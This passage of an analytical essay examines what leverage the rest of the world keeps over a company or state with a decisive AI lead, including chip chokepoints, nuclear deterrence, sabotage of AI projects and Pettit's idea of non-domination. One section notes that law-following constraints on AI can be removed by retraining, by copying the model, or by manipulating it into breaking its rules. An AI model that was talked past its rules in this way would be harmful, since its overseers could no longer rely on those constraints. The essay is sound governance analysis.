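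Developers try to avoid relying on one supplier. Anthropic spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026). If each provided a quarter of its computing, Anthropic could lose one and buy more from the other three. But TSMC makes the main chips for all four, so competition among these designers does not weaken TSMC's position. Financial Express reports that Anthropic warned investors about relying on Taiwan and said efforts to build enough advanced factories elsewhere were at an early stage.

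Cloud companies have unusual leverage over Anthropic because they also sell its models. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through them, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Google, which has a competing model, Gemini, could in principle stop investing in Anthropic, renting it computing and selling Claude to cloud customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that cloud companies might favour their own models when they set prices or allocate computing, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported.

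### Stopping deliveries and switching chips off

If a supplier refuses to sell a developer new chips, the developer still has the chips it already owns. Suppose a developer owns 1 million chips, expects another 1 million a year, and wants to finish a project that would take 1 million chips three years. It would finish in about 20 months if deliveries arrived steadily and in 36 months if they stopped, so the supplier could delay the project by about 16 months. If the developer started with 3 million chips, it would need 10.5 months with deliveries and 12 months without them, so the same refusal would delay the project by only six weeks.

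If chip suppliers refuse to sell to one developer, its rivals can overtake it. A refusal to sell to any developer would keep them all roughly where they are, which benefits whoever is ahead. The leader could also keep improving its software, and its existing chips would last a fairly long time. If 5% of them failed each year, about 60% would still work after ten years.

Switching off installed chips would be far more effective, but fewer people can do it. A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, though doing so might break a contract. It can't do that to a developer that owns its data centres, as SpaceX does, and Google's cloud business is part of the same company as its AI developers. Chip makers mostly can't control their chips remotely after selling them. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and shouldn't have one. The remaining option is to cut off the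 electricity, but a developer can weaken that threat by generating its own power.

Control over new chips gives the most leverage when a developer still needs many more than it has. Once the developer has enough to automate most of its research, the only people who can stop it in time may be those who can switch off its machines.

### Export controls and a deal between rivals

American export controls are the best evidence on how chokepoints work in practice. In October 2022 the US stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. It could restrict foreign companies too, because TSMC and others rely on American technology. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from sending China its most advanced chipmaking machines.

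The controls hurt Chinese developers without stopping them. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. The leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and many of them are Chinese. Nobody knows how much more advanced Chinese models would be without the controls.

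Nvidia lobbied against the controls because it wanted the sales. In October 2025 China announced its own export controls on rare earths, which chip makers and many other industries need, and each country then suspended some of its restrictions in return for relief from the other's. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue going to the US government.

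A deal between two AI rivals also suggests that suppliers would rather sell than withhold. SpaceX develops its own AI models and competes with Anthropic, yet it agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic computing. Kahn reports that Anthropic had committed at least $390 billion in total to four partners, including SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. If a rival that could gain from slowing Anthropic down would rather have its business, a memory maker seems very unlikely to refuse to sell because Anthropic hadn't promised a worldwide deliberation. The deal also means that a developer cut off by one cloud company may find another willing to supply it, even among its competitors.

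But SpaceX may have gained some leverage from the deal, because a company that has come to rely on a rival's data centre has worse alternatives when the contract ends.

### How suppliers could lose their leverage

A developer can replace some suppliers by designing its own chips. Google and Amazon already do this, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia. They still need a manufacturer, so leverage shifts from Nvidia towards TSMC and ASML.

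AI might reduce dependence on the rest of the chip supply chain. It could design better chips, make good ones on older machines, or reduce the number of chips a task requires. Building factories takes longer. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips. China has spent years trying to replace ASML's machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype but had not yet used it to make a working chip, and that people close to the project considered 2030 a realistic date for doing so. Robots and better AI could greatly speed up this kind of work, but they would first need factories of their own.

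Suppliers can also become too dependent on a customer to threaten it. Anthropic's suppliers could hurt it badly, but it has good reason to doubt that they would, because they would lose a lot of money too. Anthropic has promised to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for cloud computing regardless of how much it uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that Amazon's convertible notes, which turn into Anthropic shares, were worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price. If cutting Anthropic off halved its share price, Amazon would lose about $76 billion on those notes alone. Broadcom expects about $125 billion in rent from Anthropic over five years and has accepted $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, on which interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash.

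A supplier's threat is more believable if a government orders the supplier to act, because the supplier then can't back down to protect its profits. In practice, governments direct most of the chokepoints. A chip maker that set its own political conditions might be punished, as Anthropic was when it tried to limit how the Department of War used Claude.

Suppliers such as ASML and TSMC may still be able to restrain a developer for longer than its workers can, because replacing those suppliers would probably take years. During those years the developer would depend on countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. None of the three is home to a leading frontier developer, so they all have some reason to want a say in what advanced AI is for. Together they could make an inclusive deliberation on that question a condition of supplying machines, chips and memory. But all three rely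 on the US for their defence, so they would find it hard to resist US pressure. And if they got better terms only for themselves, most of the world's people would still have no leverage.

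## Bargaining power that might survive

Suppliers can restrain a developer only while it needs what they sell. After that, people who want a say in what it does will need another kind of leverage.

### Rival and widely shared AI

A company or state that leads in AI may still have rivals whose systems are nearly as good. People it treats badly can go to a rival for medicine, software or protection from hackers, so they still have a good alternative if they reject its terms. Two rivals may also compete for the same people's support. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and two years later the Soviet Union agreed to help finance it. Egypt could change partners because both powers wanted allies in the Middle East. A country with nothing to offer either side would have gained much less from their rivalry.

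Widely shared AI would help people more directly, since they could use it to defend themselves. Naam expects defenders to eventually have the advantage in software, but he thinks break-ins will get worse first because attackers adapt quickly. He would reconsider his support for spreading AI widely if he came to believe a single model could pose a serious risk of extinction.

This leverage lasts only if the rivals stay close to the leader and keep competing with it. The leader could buy them, cut off their chips, disable their data centres or agree with them to divide the world. Rivals that fall behind have ways to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. RAND, an American research institute, suggests that firms or countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead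 later if they cope better with the disruption AI causes. But ordinary people gain only if the state or company that catches up wants their support, or lets them run its AI on hardware they control.

### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons let weaker states resist much stronger ones. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on issues over which Russia would risk nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told 80,000 Hours that the outcome of such disputes depends less on wealth than on which side is willing to take the greater risk.

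To keep this leverage, a state needs a secure second strike, which is the ability to do unacceptable damage with the weapons that survive an attack. A country with much better AI might remove that ability by finding and destroying every weapon, disabling the communications that carry launch orders, or building defences that stop any weapons that survive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the attacker's choice as a formula. Let V be the value of disarming the rival, D the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, I the cost of attacking and π the chance of success. Attacking pays only if

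V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. With a 50% chance of success, an attack is justified only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. That threshold falls to about 122 at a 90% chance and about 20 at 99%, so deterrence can weaken a great deal before an attacker is certain of success. But if the attacker regards losing its cities as a thousand times worse, so that D is 1 million, then even with a 99% chance of success an attack is justified only if the prize is worth more than 10,000.

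Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI could make an attacker nearly certain of disabling a rival's nuclear forces. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be catastrophic. The rival can use decoys and jam sensors, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack. Disabling communications might not be enough either, because British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed.

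Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the main obstacle to missile defense has been cost, which AI could reduce. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million. A state can add 1,000 missiles for $1 billion, and its rival has to spend $10 billion to stop them. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the cost of stopping each missile to $100,000, the rival would need only $100 million. Pimpale adds that constellations of radar satellites could help find submarines and mobile launchers, and that more accurate weapons could reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands.

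His example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. The same article forecasts that military hardware in general will become ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the cost of stopping a missile down to the cost of building one. A much richer country could still win an arms race on those terms, but its rivals would have years to respond.

How long other states have to respond probably matters most. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage with how quickly other states adapt. They could see thousands of new satellites and interceptors and start building countermeasures, but they might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected.

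A state that expects to lose its deterrent also has a reason to use it before that happens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that a leading military power might attack before its rivals completed effective missile defences. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), AI that could locate nuclear weapons would push states towards hair-trigger alert and force them to take ambiguous warnings seriously.

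### Sabotage between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states stop one another from gaining such a lead in the first place. Under their plan, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Each state spies on its rivals' AI projects.
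2. It tells them what it would treat as a bid for dominance, such as a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human researchers.
3. If a rival goes ahead anyway, the state starts with limited sabotage, such as a cyberattack, and may go as far as destroying data centres.
4. The rival expects this and holds back.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that something like this may happen by default, because states already have reasons to fear each other's AI.

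Wildeford and Delaney think it is misleading to compare threats to sabotage AI projects with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it is hard to say which step should provoke an attack. A state could also hide a project, or rebuild it after an attack. And threats of sabotage may not be believable, since in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

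AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, adds that the plan requires some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. Researchers at RAND argued separately that if a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged, the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

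Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the plan does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded. The largest data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also think vague limits can deter, citing the American power grid, which no country has taken down with a cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond.

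This addresses the comparison with nuclear weapons better than the problem of timing. If the critical step took two weeks, a warning followed by limited sabotage might come too late. Sabotage could also shift the lead to another country instead of preventing one. Suppose China is four months behind and sets the leading American project back by a year. China would then be eight months ahead, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage China. Sabotage preserves a balance only if each side can keep doing it to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect it to work only for some years, until states can verify agreements more reliably.

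Two other proposals rely less on attacking rivals. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches advanced AI first. If this worked, a rival's lead would give it less power, and other states would keep more of their leverage without having to strike first.

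### Land, minerals and energy

AI needs data centres, power stations, mines and factories, and a leader may not control all the places that have what it wants. Whoever controls the rest can refuse access or demand something in return. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Territory matters to military projects too. As Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours, a worldwide network for tracking submarines would need sensors in contested waters. Other states could sabotage them.

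A resource gives its owners leverage only if the AI leader needs it and can't yet find it at home, replace it or take it. The owners must also be able to defend it or make it unusable. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and crews took until November to put out the last of them. Iraq still lost the war, even though it had made the oil unavailable for months.

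The leader could remove this leverage by buying what it needs before anyone realises how valuable it is, or by using AI to find substitutes. A leader based in the United States or China would start with a large territory and many of the necessary resources. Governments and large landowners would do most of the bargaining. A town that can refuse planning permission for a data centre has some leverage too, but the company can usually build somewhere else.

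### Divisions inside the holder's group

The members of a group that controls the most powerful AI may disagree about how to use it, and a losing faction may look for allies outside the group. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, who were a minority in the House of Commons, accepted amendments that gave the vote to far more British working men than they had planned, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals.

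Outsiders gain most when the group is evenly split. Suppose one faction has 51% of the group's computing power, another has 49%, and an outside country has the equivalent of 3%. The country's support would let the smaller faction overtake the larger one, so both would have reason to bid for it. If the split were 80 to 20, the same country would have almost no leverage.

To bargain with a faction, people without computing power would need to offer something else it wanted, such as votes or help in a strike. Advanced AI might make these unnecessary, so a faction's most likely outside allies are foreign governments, generals and other companies.

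A group could prevent such alliances by agreeing in advance how to divide power. One member could also take sole command of the AI, leaving the others with little to offer an ally. According to *The value of moral diversity*, a few people who seized power together would probably be close-knit and from similar backgrounds, so they might have less to fight over.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

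AI trained to refuse illegal orders could stop a coup even if nobody outside the group attempting it had any leverage left. But its refusal constrains whoever holds power without giving the public anything to bargain with, because leverage is a threat that someone can make or withdraw. The public can't offer to switch off the refusal in return for a deliberation about values.

Outsiders could gain leverage if they controlled part of an AI system. For example, if military AI carried out certain orders only after parliament approved them, parliament could withhold approval until it got something in return.

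If an AI is trained to follow the law, whoever trains it can remove that constraint by training it again. A thief who copied the model could do the same to the copy, and someone else might manipulate the AI into breaking its rules. Governments may also object to AI that refuses their orders, as the Department of War did when Anthropic limited the department's use of Claude. A ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law instead, and the AI would follow the new one. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes constitutional checks on powerful AI systems but acknowledges that such checks depend on a system of government that can distribute power.

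These systems would also mostly block actions rather than initiate them. For example, they might refuse to arrest the members of a worldwide assembly, but they wouldn't convene one unless a law required it.

### Recognition the holder can't take by force

A ruler can't force people to think he deserves his position, though he can force them to cheer. If he wants their sincere approval, this gives them leverage. Almost everyone could withhold that approval, including people with no job, weapons or property, so it is the most widely held of these sources of leverage.

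Some evidence suggests that powerful states care about their reputation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that during the American nuclear monopoly, the country's leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked attack on the Soviet Union, and they didn't want the world to see them as the aggressor. But they also didn't want another war, and they depended on voters and allies. A holder of AI power who depended on nobody might care much less about reputation.

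Winter-Levy also mentions Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology and still failed to impose its political preferences. An occupier needs many local people to cooperate if it wants the country to govern itself in a particular way, but not if it wants only the land and has machines to guard it.

A holder could also try to manufacture approval with propaganda, or care only about the opinion of a few friends. Even if it wanted wider approval, people would have to agree on what to ask for in return. If half of them praised the holder in exchange for a generous income, the other half would have less leverage from withholding their praise.

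### Trade between people who value different things

People can gain from exchange when they want different things, even if one side is far richer. Suppose a holder cares mostly about settling distant galaxies, most other people care about life on Earth, and everyone has rights over both. The holder can trade its rights on Earth for other people's rights in space, and both sides end up with more of what they value. People can also trade changes in their behaviour. For example, a rich holder that cared deeply about animals might pay people generously to stop eating meat.

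The poorer side still has to own something the holder of power can't take. If the holder could seize the galaxies and ban meat, it would not need to pay. Trade can make people's rights more valuable but can't protect those rights. *The value of moral diversity* is mainly about trade among people who still hold power, and says that everyone else might depend on the goodwill of those who do.

Deals among the powerful could still help outsiders. Suppose each member of a ruling group values a dollar spent on a good future for everyone as much as a cent spent on his own plans. Acting alone, none would spend anything on it. But if 101 members agreed to contribute a dollar each, every member would get a result worth $1.01 to him. With 50 members the deal would fail, because each would get only 50 cents' worth for his dollar. A larger ruling group might therefore pay for a worldwide deliberation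 that a smaller one wouldn't, even though nobody outside the group had the power to demand it.

### Who would have this leverage

The table shows which of these could last after a company or state gained a large lead, and which could last after a decisive one.

| Source | Who would have it | Large lead | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI | Rival states and companies, and people whose support they want | Yes, while rivals stay close | No |
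| Nuclear retaliation | Nine states | Probably | No |
| Sabotage of AI projects | A few states | Only if they act early | No |
| Land, minerals and energy | Governments and owners | Yes, until the leader replaces or seizes them | No |
| Divisions inside the group | Insiders and their allies | Yes | Only if no faction can act alone |
| Law-following AI (a constraint) | Nobody, unless outsiders must approve orders | Yes, until someone removes it | Yes, until someone removes it |
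| Recognition | Potentially everyone | If the leader wants it | If the holder wants it |
| Trade between different values | Anyone whose property is secure | Yes | If the holder respects property |

More than half of the world's people live in countries without nuclear weapons. People in nuclear states don't control the weapons, and their government might use them only to protect its own position. China, for example, could demand a share of the seats in a value deliberation and then give all of its seats to party officials.

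Leverage over whoever holds a decisive lead in AI would come mainly from recognition and trade, which ordinary people can offer as well as governments can. But both depend on what the leader wants or is willing to respect.

Nuclear weapons, sabotage and the ability to burn an oil field all provide bargaining power by threatening harm. States can misjudge such threats. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might go to war because each believes it would probably win. Such threats also give an advantage to whoever seems more willing to risk disaster.

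Spreading the ability to do harm more widely would give ordinary people more leverage, but it would be extremely dangerous. *The value of moral diversity* includes a guess that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people might destroy much of the future's value if they had the power to. At a rate of one in a million, a group of 1,000 people with that power would have a 0.1% chance of including at least one person who would use it that way, and a group of a million would have a 63% chance. That seems a good reason to prefer leverage based on being needed, even though it may disappear sooner.

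### When the advantage is decisive by definition

Whoever holds a decisive capability advantage can prevail over everyone else combined, but may still suffer heavy losses. If a state could win any war but would lose ten cities doing so, others would still have leverage because they could threaten to inflict that damage. Nuclear strategists disagree about how much damage a state would accept. According to Winter-Levy, many academics think an attacker would gain little by destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

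Winter-Levy thinks the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" combines several different things. Hendrycks and colleagues separate dominance below the nuclear level from a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could reshape world affairs on its own terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a decisive advantage as one the leader can maintain indefinitely. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear weapons.

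On the strictest reading, a decisive advantage lets its holder prevail over everyone else while suffering losses it hardly notices. Other people then get no leverage from rival AI, nuclear weapons, sabotage or control of land, because the advantage wouldn't be decisive if these could still seriously harm the holder. A group that is too divided to use its AI, or whose AI refuses to attack, doesn't yet have a decisive advantage. Once its members settle their differences or retrain the AI, other people can bargain only with things the group happens to want from them.

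Short of that point, leverage depends on the size of the lead and on what people ask for. In the earlier numerical example, the holder expected to lose 180 from a value deliberation and could gain at most 15 from an agreement, so it would accept the deliberation only to avoid an expected loss of more than 165. If rivals could destroy 300 with an attack that had a 60% chance of working, the expected loss would be 180 and the holder would accept. At 50% it would be 150, and the holder would refuse. Those rivals could still get smaller concessions, such as aid or a promise not to invade, so people may keep some bargaining power after they lose the power to demand a value deliberation. If nobody could threaten the holder, it would agree to the deliberation only if it valued other people's approval, or the deliberation itself, at more than 165.

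## What it means to depend on the holder's discretion

Suppose nobody could threaten the holder, and it convened a worldwide deliberation about values anyway. It invited people from every country, gave them years to think, and did what they recommended. The deliberation would still have depended on the holder's discretion, its freedom to act or not as it saw fit. Someone who cares only about results would say everyone else had lost nothing. Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, would say they were unfree even though the holder treated them well.

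A thought experiment by the journalist Ezra Klein shows how the two views differ. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times essay, he asks Americans to imagine a button that would put China far ahead of every other country. Pressing it would also bring Americans new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps a life without work, but they could never get control back. Someone who cares only about results should press it if the benefits are certain enough. On Pettit's view, Americans would give up their freedom by pressing it, even if China never mistreated them.

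### Why a rich holder might be generous

If only results matter, a lot depends on how generous the holder would be. An optimist can argue that generosity would be cheap. Suppose the holder commands an economy a thousand times the size of today's, and gives everyone else's wellbeing a hundredth of the weight it gives its own. Suppose also that each doubling of resources adds the same amount to wellbeing. If the holder gives away a share s, it does best by choosing the s that maximises

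ln(1 − s) + 0.01 ln(s).

The answer is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. That is a tiny share, but it is about ten times what the whole world produces today.

This works only if the holder's wants are fairly easy to satisfy. If every extra unit of resources added as much wellbeing as the last, the holder would give nothing, because a unit spent on itself would always count a hundred times as much as one given away. *The value of moral diversity* calls people whose wants are easy to satisfy "easygoers". An easygoer might want the Milky Way full of flourishing humans but care little about more distant galaxies. According to the essay, most people today are plausibly like this, but reflection or new technology could make them want far more. So a generous holder might become less generous as it thought harder about its values.

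Even an easygoing holder might keep the final say over Earth, where everyone else lives, and let a worldwide assembly decide only what happens in distant galaxies.

Results alone may not justify giving everyone a share of power either. *The value of moral diversity* estimates that if the only aim is the best possible future, between 10,000 and a million people should hold power, which is at most about one person in 8,000. Including more people makes it more likely that someone will pursue unusually good values, but also that someone will destroy a great deal. These numbers rest on guesses and leave out unfairness, and the essay's overall best guess is that the ideal number is higher.

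But dependence can make the results worse. The same essay warns that a lone ruler might be surrounded by yes-men who rely on him completely. People without power might not press for values he dislikes, for fear of losing his goodwill. An assembly that met at his invitation could therefore recommend whatever its members thought he wanted to hear.

### Pettit's kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices arbitrarily, without having to take your interests and opinions into account. A slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still dominated, because the master has that power. Pettit thinks that defining freedom as the absence of interference misses what is wrong with slavery, since this slave would count as free for as long as his master left him alone. Under Pettit's definition,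 a law that citizens control can restrict them without dominating them.

Pettit later gave an argument for this view that begins with a point made by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin:

1. A prisoner who wants to leave doesn't become free by persuading himself that he would rather stay.
2. So freedom depends on which doors are open, including doors he has no wish to use.
3. Now suppose a doorkeeper opens doors for people he likes, and the prisoner flatters him until he opens one.
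4. If the prisoner can't free himself by changing his own wishes, he can't free himself by charming the doorkeeper either.
5. Freedom therefore requires open doors and no doorkeeper who can shut them at will.

Step 4 is the easiest to reject, because the prisoner who charms the doorkeeper can leave, while the one who changes his wishes is still locked in.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects to Pettit's definition with the example of a gentle giant. The giant is strong enough to rule a village but wants only to live alone in the hills. By Pettit's definition he seems to dominate the villagers, although they live as they would if he didn't exist. Kramer and Ian Carter think people's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with them. They can still explain what is wrong with most kindly masters, because a slave who has to flatter his master can't both speak his mind and keep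 his privileges.

But a small chance of interference adds up if the power lasts long enough. If a holder has a 1% chance each year of abandoning a deliberation, the deliberation has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. At one chance in ten thousand each year, it has the same 37% chance of lasting the ten thousand years that MacAskill pictured. So Kramer and Carter have their own reason to worry about a holder's discretion, though they disagree with Pettit about whether people would still lack something if the holder were certain to stay kind.

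Another objection, from the philosopher Thomas Simpson, is that nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense. Enough of your neighbours could always band together to overpower you, and a constitution can't rule this out because it relies on those same neighbours to uphold it. Defenders of the republican view usually reply that people who haven't organised can't act at will as a master can. This reply is reasonable in the case of AI, because your neighbours would first have to persuade one another, while someone with an army of obedient machines would only have to give an order.

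### Three holders

The table applies four questions to a deliberation held by each of three kinds of holder. It assumes that elections and courts still bind the government, but that nobody outside the company can overrule its founders.

| | Elected government with a large majority | Company whose founders promise broad input | One well-meaning person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | Ministers, under pressure from the press and opposition | The founders | That person |
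| Who counts as a participant? | Citizens, and foreigners if the government invites them | Anyone the company selects | Anyone that person invites |
| Who can stop the process? | Parliament, or voters at the next election | The founders | That person |
| Who must accept the result? | Officials, if parliament makes it law | Nobody | Nobody |

By Pettit's standard, the elected government does best, because citizens who dislike a decision can challenge it in court or vote for someone else. But if the government could use its machines to stay in power after losing an election, its citizens would be like the slave of a kindly master, even if it always chose to leave. A large majority can also dominate a minority that never wins a vote, and foreigners cannot vote.

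Someone who cares only about results might prefer the well-meaning person. Suppose the government's voters would give foreigners nothing, while this person would give every human being an equal voice. Billions of people would then do better under one-person rule. But they would be relying on one person, who might change, and then on a successor, who might not share the same good intentions.

A company's promise of broad input is the easiest of the three to check against experience. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what should go into a constitution, the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. The newsletter Obsolete objects that the use of such input is "entirely up to the companies", which makes it little more than market research. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to Claude's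 constitution and credited the exercise, but the participants could not have forced it to add anything. Obsolete also complains about who sets the agenda, since companies ask people how they would adjust AI and never whether anyone should build it.

### Deliberations that bound nobody

Governments have also held careful deliberations and then ignored part of the result. In 2019 President Macron of France convened 150 people chosen by lot to propose climate policies, and promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered. They met for months, questioned experts and produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and his government and parliament weakened or dropped many others.

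The Canadian province of British Columbia gave its citizens' assembly more authority by promising in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system the assembly recommended. In 2005 almost 58% of voters supported the recommendation, but politicians had set the threshold for adopting it at 60%, so the old system stayed.

Both assemblies deliberated seriously, so fair selection and good discussion don't by themselves give a result force. A holder could bring together ten thousand people for ten years, publish their conclusions and carry on as before. French voters could at least punish Macron's party at the next election. Participants would have no comparable remedy unless something could make the holder keep a promise to accept the result.

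### The November 2026 dispute over a handover

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about another kind of dependence, on AI systems themselves. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. She quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, who wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

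Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post. He wrote that even if autocracy produced better decisions, society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for them, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". This is close to Pettit's view, since it rejects a ruler whom people don't control, even one who governs well. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* confirms that the post matches Amodei's other public statements.

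Some of the disagreement came from conflating governing society with carrying out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei distinguishes the two and has mixed views on how far AI should automate such tasks. Mills had quoted him saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But the distinction doesn't hold for a company with a decisive capability advantage, because running that company would amount to governing everyone else. Agarwal (2026) reported in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* that Altman said in February he ultimately wanted an AI to take over the leadership of OpenAI. He was talking about an ordinary company, but if OpenAI became the holder, the same plan would be the handover he opposed in November.

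Keeping AI under human control also doesn't settle which humans control it. Dean Ball of OpenAI recognises this in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on the company's website that gives his own views. The title refers to the widespread expectation that machines will displace people as the main force in society. He thinks this displacement could leave a few people with extraordinary power and everyone else with very little, or leave everyone equally powerless. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that people in the industry expect this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good.

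Altman and Amodei also say they oppose control by one company. Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026) reports that Altman rejected the idea of a single San Francisco laboratory holding the technology and distributing its benefits. When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments". Asked whether that meant handing over Anthropic, he said he didn't know about handing it over, but suggested "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments. He said this would take years to arrange. He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

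Joint governance would let people outside the company stop a process and require the company to accept a result. Citizens of the participating democracies would have some influence through their votes, but people in China or any other country outside the group would still depend on those governments' goodwill. Obsolete, which quotes the CBS exchange, notes that Amodei has also said AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive within a year. If both his estimates are right, his company could have such a system well before anyone sets up joint governance of it.

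On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman, Brockman and the company call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. He doesn't say in the post what body would decide this or who would have to obey it. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan, so they talk vaguely of "doing something democratic".

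Amodei published more detailed proposals the same day. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He describes Anthropic's current voluntary measures, including the delay to its next model, as experiments and not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore reverse them whenever it likes, but it could not lawfully ignore a regulator's order. The proposed law would remove some of the companies' discretion over dangerous models, but they would still decide whose values a safe model should serve.

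## Why promises made before a power shift may not hold

A company that expected to gain a decisive AI advantage could promise to hold a worldwide deliberation and accept the result. Even if its leaders meant it and everyone knew they did, the promise could be worth little, because the company would later be able to break it and might by then have a reason to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and have studied it mostly as a cause of war.

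### Why states fight when power is shifting

War destroys things both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fight anyway, even when neither is bluffing. One of his answers is that power may be about to shift:

1. One state is growing stronger and another is declining relative to it.
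2. The declining state wants a guarantee that its rival won't use its new strength to demand more.
3. The rising state would gladly give one, because it doesn't want a war while it is still weak.
4. Once it is strong, it can demand more anyway, and the other state will have to accept.
5. Both states know this from the start. The declining state therefore discounts the guarantee, and may prefer to fight while its chances are better.

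Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* stresses that both sides would prefer a reliable guarantee to a costly war. They can still end up at war without either being wicked or mistaken. In Fearon's model, each state understands the other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change.

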